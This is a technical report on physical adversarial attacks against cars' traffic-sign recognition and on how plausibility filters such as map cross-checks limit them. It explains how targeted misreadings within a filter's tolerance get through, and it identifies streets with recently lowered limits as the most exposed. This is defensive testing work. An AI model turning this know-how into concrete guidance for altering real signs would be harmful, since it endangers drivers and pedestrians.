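# How attackers can keep traffic-sign misreadings within a car's plausibility checks, and how to test for it

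## How cars read signs and check that the reading makes sense

Traffic sign recognition is a driver-assistance technology that uses a camera behind the windshield to film the road and software to find the signs and interpret them. It supplies the speed limit shown on many dashboards, and in some cars it also sets the cruise control speed. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found cameras used for sign recognition in at least 13. European Union law requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, a system that determines the speed limit and warns the driver or holds the car back. According to Mobileye (2022), which supplies camera systems to many carmakers, the requirement took effect in July 2022 for new models and in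 July 2024 for models already in production.

The software makes mistakes, and engineers have long tried to catch them by comparing each reading with other information in the car. A plausibility filter is a set of rules that accepts or rejects a reading based on such comparisons, using information such as the map, the type of road or the last speed limit. Almost any filter would reject a reading of 85 mph on a city street, but a 35 mph sign misread as 45 may well pass. Whether an accidental misreading passes is a matter of chance, but someone who alters a sign on purpose can aim for a misreading that the filter will accept.

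### From the sign to the speed of the car

A car's camera produces a stream of images, and a detector, today almost always a neural network, searches each image for signs and marks where they are. A classifier then assigns each marked patch to a category, such as "speed limit 35" or "stop". Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) point out in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, that both steps use only camera images. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, cannot correct a misread number.

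Wang and colleagues observed that commercial systems commonly store a sign's type and position until the car has passed it, whereas ordinary object tracking usually discards a detection within three seconds. A single detection can therefore be enough to display a sign on the dashboard, whether or not the sign is real.

The filter sits between the classifier and whatever uses the limit. If it accepts a reading of 35, that becomes the current limit. If it rejects the reading, the car must use another source, such as the limit stored in its map, or show no limit. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which contains the technical rules for intelligent speed assistance, allows a car that cannot determine the limit to show an assumed one if it puts a question mark next to the number.

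Under the same rules, the system must determine the limit no later than two seconds after the car passes the sign, and must display it at least whenever the car exceeds it. The manufacturer chooses between a warning and a speed control. One permitted warning starts with a flashing light and adds a sound after three to six seconds, with a shorter delay the further the car is over the limit. A speed control cuts engine power, and the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder. Both react only when the car exceeds the limit the system has determined. If the system reads a 35 sign as 45, neither reacts to a car travelling between those speeds, as it should, but neither makes the car go faster.

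Carmakers differ in whether and how they connect the sign reader to cruise control. Honda's *About Traffic Sign Recognition System* describes only a display on the gauge, where the sign blinks when the car exceeds the limit by a set margin. In Kia's *Changing the set speed*, an arrow on the instrument cluster prompts the driver, who accepts the new speed with a switch. Kia's *Auto set speed change (if equipped with navigation)* describes a function that changes the set speed automatically when the limit changes, provided the driver had set cruise control to the posted limit. It works only on roads with limits above 45 mph. BMW lets the driver choose whether the car adopts a new limit automatically or at the press of a button. Ford has a cruise control that takes its set speed directly from the sign, with an offset above or below if the driver wants one. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Assistance* (2026),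 a protocol for rating new cars, uses the term intelligent adaptive cruise control for systems that adopt the limit "with or without driver confirmation".

Requiring the driver to confirm a detected speed limit offers little protection if the driver confirms out of habit. In the 2016 Tesla cars that the security company McAfee tested, double-tapping a lever set the cruise control to the detected limit. A car that had read an altered 35 sign as 85 began to accelerate. The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* explained that the driver had to double-tap the lever after the misreading and could still brake.

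### The checks, and why they leave some room

Cars also make many errors with unaltered signs. To be approved in Europe, a car must determine the correct speed limit over at least 90% of the distance in a road test, and over at least 80% of the distance on each type of road. The European Commission excludes signs with significant damage, including vandalism, from this requirement, so passing the test is little evidence that a car can read altered signs.

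Measuring accuracy by distance can make a car seem better at reading signs than it is, because the car can drive for miles on a limit that it read correctly once. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, tested three cars and counted how often each was right at the points where the limit changed. According to Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research calls for Intelligent Speed Assist rethink*, the worst car was right for 91% of the distance but at only 74% of the changes, while the best was right for 98% of the distance and at 90% of the changes. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* identified the worst car as the MG ZS. More advanced automation does not seem to have solved the problem. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reported that the system frequently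 exceeded speed limits.

So a filter has honest work to do even if nobody ever attacks it. Five checks recur in designs for it.

- A legal-values check rejects any number that no speed sign in the country carries; the catalogue of national signs in the European Commission's regulation could supply the list.
- A road-type check compares the reading with the speeds allowed on a city street, a country road or a motorway, using information that the navigation system passes to the sign reader in *Method and device for traffic sign recognition and navigation*, a patent that goes back to a German filing of 1998.
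- A size-of-change check rejects too large a jump from the last limit, and its nearest published relative is a rule from Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues (2010), in *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography*, whose prototype ignored any increase in the limit while the car was on an exit lane.
- A map cross-check compares the reading with the speed limit or sign stored in the car's map for that spot, and in the Bosch patent by Ewert (2020), in *Method and device for traffic sign recognition*, a match produces a confirmation signal.
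- A traffic check compares the reading with the speeds of vehicles at the sign; Stenneth (2020), in *Method and system for handling misclassification of speed signs*, a patent of the map company HERE, turns the average and spread of those speeds into a reliability score and shows the map's limit when the score is too low.

Patents are good evidence that somebody designed a check, but weak evidence that a particular car runs it. Commercial sign readers are closed to outsiders, as Wang and colleagues note, and the rules that check their readings are no easier to inspect. Stenneth illustrates the purpose of such a check with a car travelling at 100 km/h past a road sign marked "17b", which the software misreads as a limit of 70. The system compares the reading with the car's speed and suppresses it, because the difference suggests that the 70 is not a speed limit.

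How strict a filter is depends on its tolerance, which is how far a reading may differ from what the filter expects before the filter rejects it. All the readings that it would let through at a given place and time, true or false, make up its accepted set. For a simple map cross-check one can write the set down. If L is the list of legal limits, m the limit in the map and t the tolerance, the accepted set is

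A = { v in L : |v − m| ≤ t }

Suppose legal limits run from 15 to 85 mph in steps of 5, the map correctly lists 35 mph, and the tolerance is 10 mph. Then A, the set of accepted readings, contains 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45. The filter rejects a reading of 85 but accepts four wrong values, two of which are too high.

The filter needs some tolerance because the map is sometimes wrong. Bargeton and colleagues observed that map data are incomplete and sometimes out of date, and that a fixed map cannot contain temporary limits at roadworks or changing limits on electronic signs. A filter with no tolerance would reject a true reading of 25 at roadworks because the map still held 35. This rejection of a true reading is called a false alarm. Bargeton and colleagues also found a case in which the camera and map agreed on the wrong limit. Near a motorway exit, the camera read a sign for the main road while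 the positioning system placed the car on that road.

In the preamble to its regulation, the European Commission describes a camera combined with satellite positioning and up-to-date maps as the state of the art. But it also says that a real numerical sign should always take precedence over any other information in the vehicle. A designer who follows both statements can use the map to question a reading, but cannot always let the map override it.

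### What an attacker can do to a reading

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong, often while people still read it correctly. Road signs suit such attacks because they stand in public, where an attacker can reach them without needing access to the car.

A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong reading, while other attacks succeed with any wrong reading. The attacker can therefore choose a reading that the plausibility filter will accept. Guessing which readings it accepts doesn't require a copy of the map. The map and the sign agree in most places, so the attacker can choose a number close to the one painted on the sign.

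Other attacks target the detector. A hiding attack stops the system from detecting a sign that is there, so a plausibility check has no reading to test. An appearing attack makes the system detect a sign that is not there. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) reports that a driver-alert unit announced a traffic sign projected from a drone. A plausibility check might catch this kind of attack, because the false sign still has to carry some value that the car can compare with the map.

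Attackers rarely have access to the car's own model. An attack is called white-box when the attacker has full access to the model and black-box when the attacker does not know its inner workings. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the attack on one model, often a public one, and then uses it on another whose inner workings are unknown. Wang and colleagues consider transfer attacks the most realistic threat to commercial cars.

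A static attack is made without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Suppose an engineer takes an altered sign that a car reads as 85, adds a map cross-check with a tolerance of 10, and shows the car the same sign again. The filter rejects the reading every time, and the engineer could report complete success. But an adaptive attacker would aim for a reading within the tolerance, such as 45, and the engineer's test doesn't show whether that would work. Researchers have used adaptive attacks to break many defences against adversarial examples that had held up against static attacks.

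### The case for the filter

Even so, people on both sides of the problem have recommended something like this filter. When McAfee published its Tesla test, Mobileye replied that the system was there to assist a human driver and that the alteration could fool people as well. *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) quoted its statement that autonomous vehicles "will not rely on sensing alone" and that crowdsourced mapping and other data would back up the camera. Two years later Mobileye was confident that its cameras could pass the European tests unaided, but it offered its crowdsourced maps as well, saying that safety-critical applications need redundancy. In its examples, the map fills a gap left by a sign that is out of view, behind a tree or worn by the weather. When the camera reads a sign clearly but gets the limit wrong by 10 mph, the map helps only if the tolerance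 is tight.

*ITPATCH* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) also proposes high-definition maps, which record the traffic signs along each road, as a potential defence. The paper describes an attack on sign readers that uses fluorescent ink, which stays invisible until ultraviolet light falls on it. The attack still succeeded at least 96.72% of the time against five common defences, all of which process the image or strengthen the model that reads it. The paper's case for maps is that signs seldom change, changes usually need official approval that a map provider can follow, and ink on a sign doesn't change the map. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but the paper gives measurements only for the other five defences. It also recommends that cars keep their sensors, to handle unexpected road conditions and the time before a map is updated.

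The filter's main strength is that the map is largely independent of the car's camera. A map cross-check works the same way whether tape, ink or a projector caused the misreading, and a better attack on the neural network does not widen the check's tolerance. The independence is not perfect, since crowdsourced maps come from other cars' cameras, and in Stenneth's design a reading with a high enough score can update the map. Still, an attacker who has altered one sign would find it much harder to change the map as well.

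The filter also removes the most extreme errors. In the example with a stored limit of 35, an attacker can aim for 14 wrong limits, up to 85, if there is no filter. With the filter, four remain and the highest is 45. The attacker can also still hide the sign. This report therefore examines the claim that a plausibility filter reduces the attacker's choices without eliminating them.

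## Listing the wrong readings that a filter accepts

The number of wrong speed limits that a filter accepts varies by location. An engineer can list them for each location without a camera or an altered sign. There are few legal speed limits and the engineer knows the filter's rules, so they can check every limit against every rule. The list may include misreadings that no attacker can cause in practice, but a wrong limit that is not on the list cannot pass the filter at that location, however good the attack is.

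### From one rule to several

The accepted set of a simple map cross-check depends only on m, the limit in the map. With more rules, it depends on more of the car's situation, or context, such as the road type r and the last limit p that the car accepted. The filter is then a function that assigns an accepted set to each context:

A(m, r, p) = { v in L : r allows v, |v − p| ≤ d and |v − m| ≤ t }

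L and t are again the list of legal limits and the map tolerance, and d is the largest change that the filter allows from the last limit. If the real sign shows s, the attacker's options are the rest of the set:

E = A(m, r, p) without s

Each rule accepts its own set of wrong readings, and a reading must pass every rule, so A is the intersection of those sets. Adding a rule can therefore shrink A or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it. If the filter instead accepts any reading that passes at least one rule, A is the union of the sets, and each added rule can let in more errors.

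A sign has only one true value, so any filter that accepts two or more readings accepts at least one that is wrong. E, the set of wrong readings the filter accepts, is empty only if the filter accepts only the true value or rejects every reading.

### A 35 mph street

This example adds the other two rules to the earlier case of a 35 mph street with a correct map and a tolerance of 10 mph. The numbers are invented for illustration. Roads of this type can have limits from 25 to 55 mph. The last limit was also 35 mph, and the filter allows a change of at most 15 mph. The table adds one rule at a time, and "overspeed" is how far a reading is above the true limit.

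| Rules in force | Accepted readings | Wrong | Too high | Largest overspeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal values only | 15 to 85 | 14 | 10 | 50 mph |
| With road type | 25 to 55 | 6 | 4 | 20 mph |
| With size of change | 25 to 50 | 5 | 3 | 15 mph |
| With map cross-check | 25 to 45 | 4 | 2 | 10 mph |

The road-type rule looks the most useful in the table partly because it was applied first. The map cross-check alone would have left the same four errors (25, 30, 40 and 45), since all of them also satisfy the other two rules. An engineer who tested the filter only where the map was right might conclude that the other two rules were unnecessary.

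The largest overspeed follows from a short formula. If R is the highest limit that the road type allows, no accepted reading can exceed the true limit by more than the smallest of these three numbers:

m − s + t,  p − s + d,  R − s

On this street the three numbers are 10, 15 and 20, so the map sets the bound. The first number grows if the map's limit is too high, and the second if the last limit was too high.

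The last limit is usually an earlier camera reading, so one accepted error can widen the set of wrong readings that the filter accepts at the next sign. Suppose the map has no limit for this street, so only the other two rules apply. An attacker gets a 35 sign accepted as 50, and the next sign is also 35. The filter now measures changes from 50, so it accepts everything from 35 to 55, and the largest overspeed rises from 15 to 20. If the next sign is 30, the filter rejects the true reading because it is 20 below the false one. The size-of-change rule limits each change but not their total. A map cross-check doesn't have this weakness, as long as the map's limit does not depend on what the car has just read.

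### When the map is out of date

Suppose the authorities have lowered the limit on the street from 45 to 35, but the map still says 45. The other rules are unchanged and the last limit was 35. The map cross-check now accepts 35 to 55, and the size-of-change rule removes 55. The filter therefore accepts 35, 40, 45 and 50.

The filter now accepts three wrong readings instead of four, but the attacker is better off because all three are too high and the largest overspeed has risen from 10 to 15 mph. A count of accepted errors is therefore a poor measure of a filter, and the list also has to show the direction and size of each error. The example also shows that the size-of-change rule is useful when the map is wrong. It removes the worst error here, although it removed nothing that the map cross-check would have accepted when the map was right.

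If the stored limit is wrong by more than the tolerance, the filter rejects the correct reading. With 50 in the map and 35 on the sign, the filter accepts 40, 45 and 50, all of which are wrong. A car that falls back on the map after rejecting a reading would use 50 even if the sign were unaltered. An attacker who made the car read 40 would bring it closer to the true limit.

A map limit that is too low is less useful to an attacker who wants the car to speed. If the limit has gone up from 25 to 35 and the map still shows 25, the filter accepts 25, 30 and 35, and the two wrong readings, 25 and 30, are both too low. Streets with recently lowered limits are therefore the first places to look for dangerous misreadings that the filter accepts.

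A computer can find the worst contexts by listing every accepted error in each one. With 15 limits and, say, four road types, there are 15 × 4 × 15 = 900 combinations of map limit, road type and last limit. Each can occur with any of 15 true limits, which gives only 13,500 cases to check. Many of these cases will be rare or absurd, such as a 15 mph street that the map lists at 85. Running the same calculation over a real road map, with plausible map errors added, would show how often the bad cases occur.

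### Why exact agreement with the map is no solution

A designer could set the tolerance to zero, so that the filter accepts a reading only if it equals the limit in the map. Where the map is right, the filter would then reject any wrong number an attacker could produce. But the camera could never supply a new limit, because the filter would reject any reading that differs from the map, and the car would use the map's number or show no limit. The filter would reject temporary limits at roadworks, as well as every permanent new limit until the next map update.

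The camera could still confirm the map's limit or cast doubt on it, which is of some use. But the European Commission wants real signs to take precedence over the map, and they no longer would. Requiring exact agreement would also be unsafe where the map is out of date. If the map stored 45 for the 35 mph street, the filter would reject the true reading and accept only 45, so an attacker who made the camera read 45 would get that limit confirmed.

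Any tolerance wide enough to accept new speed limits also accepts some misreadings. Suppose two streets are of the same type, and both have a map limit of 35 and a last limit of 35. On the first street, the authorities put up a 45 sign yesterday. On the second, the sign still shows 35, but someone has altered it so that the car reads 45. The filter receives the same reading, map limit, last limit and road type in both cases, so it accepts both readings or rejects both.

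More rules about the same inputs would not help, because a rule can separate a true value from a false one only if one satisfies it and the other breaks it. The designer can choose which mistake to risk by setting the tolerance, but telling the two streets apart requires new evidence. The speed of other traffic, which the HERE patent uses, might provide some, although drivers on 35 mph and 45 mph streets often travel at similar speeds.

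### Rules about what a sign looks like

The camera image contains evidence that the map and the last limit do not. On the 35 mph street, a stop sign misread as a 45 mph limit passes all three rules because none of them checks what kind of sign is there. The sign's shape reveals this error, because stop signs are octagons and American speed limit signs are rectangles.

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes KEMLP, a sign reader built around such knowledge. It has 19 models. One is an ordinary classifier that names the sign, and the other 18 detect features such as an octagonal border, an arrow or a particular number. The system covers 12 types of German sign and has two rules for each. The permissive rule infers the sign from a feature, so an octagonal border means that the sign is a stop sign. The preventive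 rule gives a feature that the sign must have, so a stop sign must have an octagonal border.

KEMLP does not reject a reading outright when it breaks a rule. It gives each possible answer a score:

score = a constant for that answer + the classifier's weight, if the classifier chose it + the weights of all the rules it satisfies

The probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to its score. Suppose stickers on a stop sign make the classifier misread it as a speed limit, while the octagon detectors are still right. The classifier's weight is added to the score of "not a stop sign", and the permissive rule's weight is added to the score of "stop sign", because "not a stop sign" breaks that rule. If the constants are equal, the system corrects the error whenever the permissive rule has more weight than the classifier. The preventive rule doesn't affect the result, because the border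 really is an octagon, so both answers satisfy the rule and it adds the same amount to both scores.

The system learns its weights in training. The classifier was almost perfect on clean images, so training on those alone would have given it a dominant weight and made the rules irrelevant. Gürel and colleagues therefore added artificial cases in which they changed the classifier's answer at random, so the system had to rely on the other models too.

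KEMLP's gain was largest on stickers. Gürel and colleagues digitally added stickers from an earlier attack to 40 images of stop signs. The classifier alone got 5% of them right and KEMLP got 87.5%, with no loss on the clean versions. They also tested attacks that change every pixel slightly, on signs of all 12 types. When each pixel could change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, KEMLP raised accuracy from 43.13% to 71.76%. At 32 steps, it raised accuracy from 3.63% to only 26.13%. On clean signs, accuracy fell slightly, from 99.38% to 98.28%.

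These attacks were designed to fool the classifier, not the detectors around it. Standard attack methods cannot work through some of KEMLP's steps, so to attack the whole system, Gürel and colleagues trained a copy to imitate its answers and built attacks on the copy. At 8 steps, the ordinary classifier was still right on 60.52% of the resulting images, compared with 43.13% under the direct attack on the classifier, so the copy-based attack was a weaker test. The figures show that shape and content rules can repair many of a classifier's errors, but they are much weaker evidence about an attacker who also sets out to fool the detectors.

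### Where appearance rules run out

The sticker test used only stop signs, which have a border that no other sign shares. Six of KEMLP's 12 sign types have such a border. The 20, 50 and 120 km/h signs do not, because all three show a number inside a red ring. A rule that speed limit signs have a red ring cannot separate 50 from 20 or 30, so KEMLP also has a digit reader.

A digit reader helps tell two numbers apart. It works on the outlines of the sign's content, so an alteration that fools the classifier may not fool the digit reader. But both models depend on the same digits, so an attacker who changes how those digits look may affect both.

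The mathematics of KEMLP shows why this matters. In a simplified case with n permissive and n preventive models, Gürel and colleagues prove that accuracy is at least

1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

where α is how often a model supports or vetoes an answer when it should, and ε is how often it does so when it should not. With α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee is about 72% for n = 1 and 99.8% for n = 5. The proof assumes that the models make their errors independently. For a 50 limit, KEMLP has one permissive and one preventive rule, and only the permissive one, which uses the digits, distinguishes it from a 20 limit. Adding more border or colour detectors would raise n without helping to separate the two numbers.

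Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024) measure how much a rule can contribute in *COLEP*, a later system with 28 rules about the shape, border colour and content of German signs. For a preventive rule such as "a stop sign is an octagon", the measure is the probability that a sign other than a stop sign lacks the feature. If every sign in the data were an octagon, that probability would be zero and the rule would be useless. Kang and colleagues conclude that a rule which holds for almost all types of sign does not improve robustness and should have a low weight.

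An appearance rule's score depends on which other signs one counts. Take the rule that a 50 limit has a red ring, and apply it to KEMLP's 12 sign types, assuming that all are equally common. Of the other 11 types, only the 20 and 120 limits and the blank "no vehicles" sign have the same ring. The rule therefore rules out eight of the 11 and scores about 0.73, which looks useful. If one counts only other speed limits, it scores zero. For a plausibility filter, the rule should be scored against the wrong readings still in the accepted set. On the 35 mph street those are 25, 30, 40 and 45, which all appear on signs with the same shape, border and colours as the real one. Appearance rules remove "stop sign read as 45" from the list of accepted errors but leave those four.

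Even a rule that does separate two signs may not settle the matter if its weight is modest. Kang and colleagues give the example of a speed limit sign that an attack has made the classifier call a stop sign with a probability of 0.9. The octagon detector correctly finds no octagon. With a rule of weight w, the corrected probability is

0.9 / (0.1 × e^w + 0.9)

At w = 1.5, the weight in their experiments, this probability is about 0.67, so "stop sign" is still the more likely answer. The weight would have to exceed about 2.2 to bring the probability below one half. A strict filter corresponds to an infinite weight, which reduces the probability to zero but also rejects a true stop sign whenever the octagon detector fails.

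COLEP's final output is a set of possible signs, designed to contain the true one at least 90% of the time. This set comes from the image, whereas a filter's accepted set comes from the map or the road. In a test on German signs with an attack designed against the complete system, the sets contained the true sign 97% of the time and held 2.13 signs on average. A comparable method without rules averaged 2.36, so the rules reduced the set size by about a tenth, but usually more than one sign was still possible.

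### Errors that are already consistent

The general argument for this kind of defence comes from *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which is that the rules have a chance of exposing an error as long as the attacker cannot fool all the models in a logically consistent way. To pass off a stop sign as a 45 limit, the attacker would also have to hide the octagon, the red background and the word "stop", which is hard. But an attacker who wants a 35 limit read as 45 only has to change the number, because the shape, the border and the words "speed limit" already fit the false reading.

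Results from a related system, *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), fit this explanation. CARE was tested on certified accuracy, the share of images for which one can prove that the answer is right and that no alteration up to a given size will change it. On German signs, CARE reached 84.4%, compared with 83.3% for the best earlier method. The increase was larger on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, from 36.0% to 61.8%, and on images of five-letter words, from 24.8% to 73.6%.

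The starting points and permitted alterations differed, so the three gains are not strictly comparable, and there was less room for improvement on signs. The tasks also differ in how much information the rules can use. The animal rules draw on 85 attributes, such as fur and colour, so two animals usually differ in several of them. The word test used only 50 of the nearly 12 million possible five-letter strings, so a misread letter will rarely produce another word on the list. But if the 3 in 35 is replaced with any other digit from 1 to 9, seven of the eight results are legal speed limits in the example, so a legal-values rule would catch only 95.

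The certified figure for signs also covers only very small alterations. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do in such work, turning a single black pixel white exceeds the 0.4 change that Zhang and colleagues allowed. The figure is therefore little reassurance against tape or paint on a digit.

*Explainable and Trustworthy Traffic Sign Detection for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad, 2023) describes a stop sign detector that extracts a sign's colours, shape, words and digits and learns a logical rule from examples. Given one stop sign and one other sign, it learned that a sign is a stop sign if it contains a word closely matching "stop". It did not need the colour or the octagon. The rule identified every stop sign in two sets of attack images that other researchers had made to fool neural networks. These were static attacks, so the result does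 not show how the detector would cope with an attack on its text reader. A simple rule like this is also hard to extend to numbers.

Chaghazardi and colleagues tested only stop signs, whose word and shape are both distinctive. The obvious counterpart for speed limits would be to classify a sign as a 45 limit if it contains the number 45. Whether that rule stops an attack depends on whether the attacker can make the digit reader misread the 3 on a 35 sign as a 4.

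## Finding which accepted values an attacker can cause

With a correct map, the filter on the 35 mph street accepts four wrong readings: 25, 30, 40 and 45. An attacker can use only the ones they can make the car read. These depend on the camera, the classifier and the look of the digits, so finding them takes experiments. Researchers have made classifiers read 35 as 45 in laboratories. They have also made production cars misread speed limits, but the best-known false reading was 85, which most filters would reject.

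### Keeping a misreading stable as the car approaches

As a car approaches a sign, its camera films the sign from changing distances and angles, often in changing light. A pattern that fools a classifier in one photograph may fail in the next. Researchers therefore optimise the pattern over many views at once. They pick the wrong reading they want, t, and search for an alteration that minimises

(average loss over all views) + (penalty for the size of the alteration)

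The loss for one view falls as the classifier becomes more confident that the altered sign shows t. A program calculates the loss for a batch of views, changes the pattern slightly to lower the average, and repeats this many times. A pattern that works only from straight ahead has a high average loss, so the program moves away from it.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used this approach on real road signs. They combined simulated changes of view with real photographs, because simulation alone can miss physical effects. They altered only the face of the sign, since an attacker cannot control the background, and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

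An attack's average success rate can hide individual views in which it fails. In one test by Eykholt and colleagues, stickers made a classifier read a stop sign as an 80 km/h limit from 12 of 15 camera positions. They expected a car to classify only some of its video frames and use the majority result. If so, an attack would not have to work in every view. Wang and colleagues observed commercial systems that store a sign after a single detection, and an attack on those might need to succeed in even fewer frames.

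### Why a chosen reading is harder to cause than any wrong one

A classifier scores each possible reading and outputs the one with the highest score. An attacker can cause an error by making any wrong reading score higher than the true one, but to cause a particular misreading, the attacker must make the chosen reading score higher than all the others.

An attacker who faces a filter has a task somewhere between the two, because any reading in E, the set of wrong readings that the filter accepts, will do. If t is in E, then for any given attack

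P(reads t) ≤ P(reads anything in E) ≤ P(reads anything wrong)

where P is the share of views in which it happens. A published success rate for one accepted value is therefore a lower bound on how often that attack would get past the filter, and the rate for any error is an upper bound.

Eykholt and colleagues give both rates for the same stickers. They had cropped their images by hand, so they repeated the test with partly random crops. In the repeat test, their American classifier misread the stop sign in 90% of images, including 70% where it read a 45 mph limit. For their German classifier, the rates were 100% and 60%. A filter that accepted 45 would let through misreadings in between 70% and 90% of the American images, depending on how the classifier read the other 20%.

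Attacks designed to cause any misreading, rather than a chosen one, can be very effective, at least on stored images. *A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers* (Khan, Chowdhury and Khan, 2022) tested four such attacks on a classifier for 18 types of American sign. The weakest attack cut its accuracy from 98% to 75%, and the other three cut it to between 8% and 13%. But a speed limit sign misread as a merge sign counts as a success in such a test, even though it produces no false speed limit for the filter to accept.

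*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests patches that cover only the edge of a sign and leave its number visible. On printed signs, the patches caused an error in 78% of photographs with the classifier they were made for, and in 43% to 52% with three others. Ji, Hu and colleagues deliberately did not target a particular wrong reading, because allowing any wrong reading gives the optimisation more freedom. An attacker whose wrong reading must pass a plausibility filter has less of that freedom.

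Bright surrounding light also makes it harder to cause a chosen reading. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (February 2026), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues cast patterns of near-infrared light, which people cannot see but many car cameras record, onto signs. Their attacker does not know how the classifier works internally, but can submit images and see the probabilities it assigns. The table gives their success rates for simulated attacks on German signs at three levels of surrounding light.

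| Attack | 10 lux | 2,000 lux | 4,000 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as 20 km/h | 96% | 92% | 41% |
| Speed limit read as 120 km/h | 99.9% | 99.6% | 63% |
| Stop sign read as a chosen limit | 76% | 69% | 15% |
| Any sign read wrongly | 95% | 94% | 68% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the last one covers all 43 types of sign in the data, which is probably why its rate in dim light is lower than the rate for 120 km/h. But as the light gets brighter, attacks that need a chosen reading fail sooner than attempts to cause any error. At 5,000 lux, attacks that needed a chosen reading worked at most 10% of the time, while 29% of attempts to cause any error still worked. Ordinary daylight is often brighter than 10,000 lux, so this attack is mainly a problem at night, at dusk and in shade.

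Turning a stop sign into a speed limit was the hardest task at every light level. In the darkest setting it took 376 trial images on average, compared with 28 for turning one speed limit into 120 km/h. Zimmer and colleagues think this is because stop signs and speed-limit signs look so different. Filter rules about shape and colour cannot catch the easier attacks, which turn one speed limit into another.

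### Plausible errors in the laboratory

In a white-box attack, Eykholt and colleagues made a classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph limit, the error that the number checks on the 35 mph street miss. They had trained the classifier on 17 common types of American sign. They photographed altered signs from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. The classifier read a poster of a subtly altered stop sign as a 45 mph limit from all 15 positions, and did the same for a real stop sign with black and white stickers. Stickers that imitated graffiti caused the error from 10 of the 15 positions.

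They then drove towards the signs at up to 20 mph with a smartphone camera and checked every tenth frame. The classifier read the sign as 45 in every frame with the poster and in 84.8% of those with the black and white stickers. It read the unaltered sign correctly throughout.

These high rates depend heavily on the classifier. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) compared eight network designs and found that the small network from this experiment was the easiest to attack. They also printed altered stop signs and moved a camera towards them. Among networks trained on American signs, subtle alterations produced the attacker's chosen reading 100% of the time with the small network, 52% with a larger one and never with a third. When they trained the small network on German signs instead, the rate was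 1.7%.

When the third network had learned German signs, a subtle alteration never succeeded against it, but a more visible one succeeded 100% of the time. Pavlitska and colleagues also point out that a success rate of zero does not mean the network read the sign correctly, because it may have given a different wrong answer. An engineer therefore cannot apply one classifier's success rate to another, even if both learned from the same pictures.

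Zimmer and colleagues ran the simulations that come closest to the 35 mph street, using American signs. They tried to make a classifier read 25, 30 and 35 mph signs as 45, and 30, 35 and 45 mph signs as 25. At up to 2,000 lux, both attacks worked on every image, so they must have worked on every 35 mph sign. An attacker could therefore make that classifier produce at least two of the four wrong readings that the filter accepts, including the highest. But the classifier used the small design that Pavlitska and colleagues found easiest to fool, and the attacker could query it freely.

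Zimmer and colleagues also tested their method on real signs, at about 1,000 lux. Outdoors, nine of ten patterns made a classifier read a German speed limit as a chosen lower one, and eight of ten made it read a chosen higher one. When they drove past at 30 km/h, the lowering attack worked in 98% of frames and the raising attack in 90%. A filter that waits for several matching frames would do little against errors this steady. A map cross-check might do better, because the only misreading they specify from these tests is a large one, 100 km/h read as 30.

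They expect map checks to offer little protection, arguing that map data are often missing or out of date and that a car that reads 20 km/h where the map shows 80 will probably brake anyway. They did not test this. A car with a working map cross-check would reject the 20 unless its designer had decided that it should always follow the lower of two conflicting limits.

On the street, an attacker would usually need a transfer attack. Zimmer and colleagues found that their patterns transferred between four classifiers at rates of 56% to 77%, but they counted any wrong reading as a success. The rate for a specific wrong reading would probably be lower.

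### What production cars have misread

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), from the automotive supplier Harman, tested whether such patterns would also fool a car whose software they could not inspect. They made about 1,500 altered speed limit signs using their own classifiers. They showed the signs on a television screen to a camera connected to a different classifier, and kept about 100 that fooled it from more than 90% of the viewing angles. They printed a smaller set of these at full size and put them up around a test track in Israel. They then drove past at 30 to 70 km/h, in changing light, and recorded the limit the car's own sign reader reported.

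About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did worked on almost every lap. The 40% includes signs that froze the sign reader for about a minute, which the researchers had not expected but counted as successes. It covers only signs that had passed the screening, so it overstates how often an arbitrary altered sign would work. This does little to reduce the threat, because an attacker can also screen signs and needs only one that works.

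Which wrong limit the car reads matters more here than how often it misreads a sign. Morgulis and colleagues list four reactions: the car read the true limit, read the limit they had chosen, did not react, or froze. The list contains no other wrong limit, so when this production system misread a sign, it read the value they wanted, even though they had built the attack on other classifiers. The chosen values included 30, 50, 60, 80 and 120 km/h, but the paper gives no success rate for each and does not mention map data.

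McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports different errors in the laboratory and on the road. The researchers first put stickers on a 35 mph sign and showed it to their own classifier through a webcam. The classifier read 45, and the attack also worked on three well-known public networks. They then tested adversarial stickers against two 2016 Teslas with Mobileye cameras, and the cars read 85. The cars still read 85 after the researchers had removed stickers one by one until only a two-inch piece of black tape was left.

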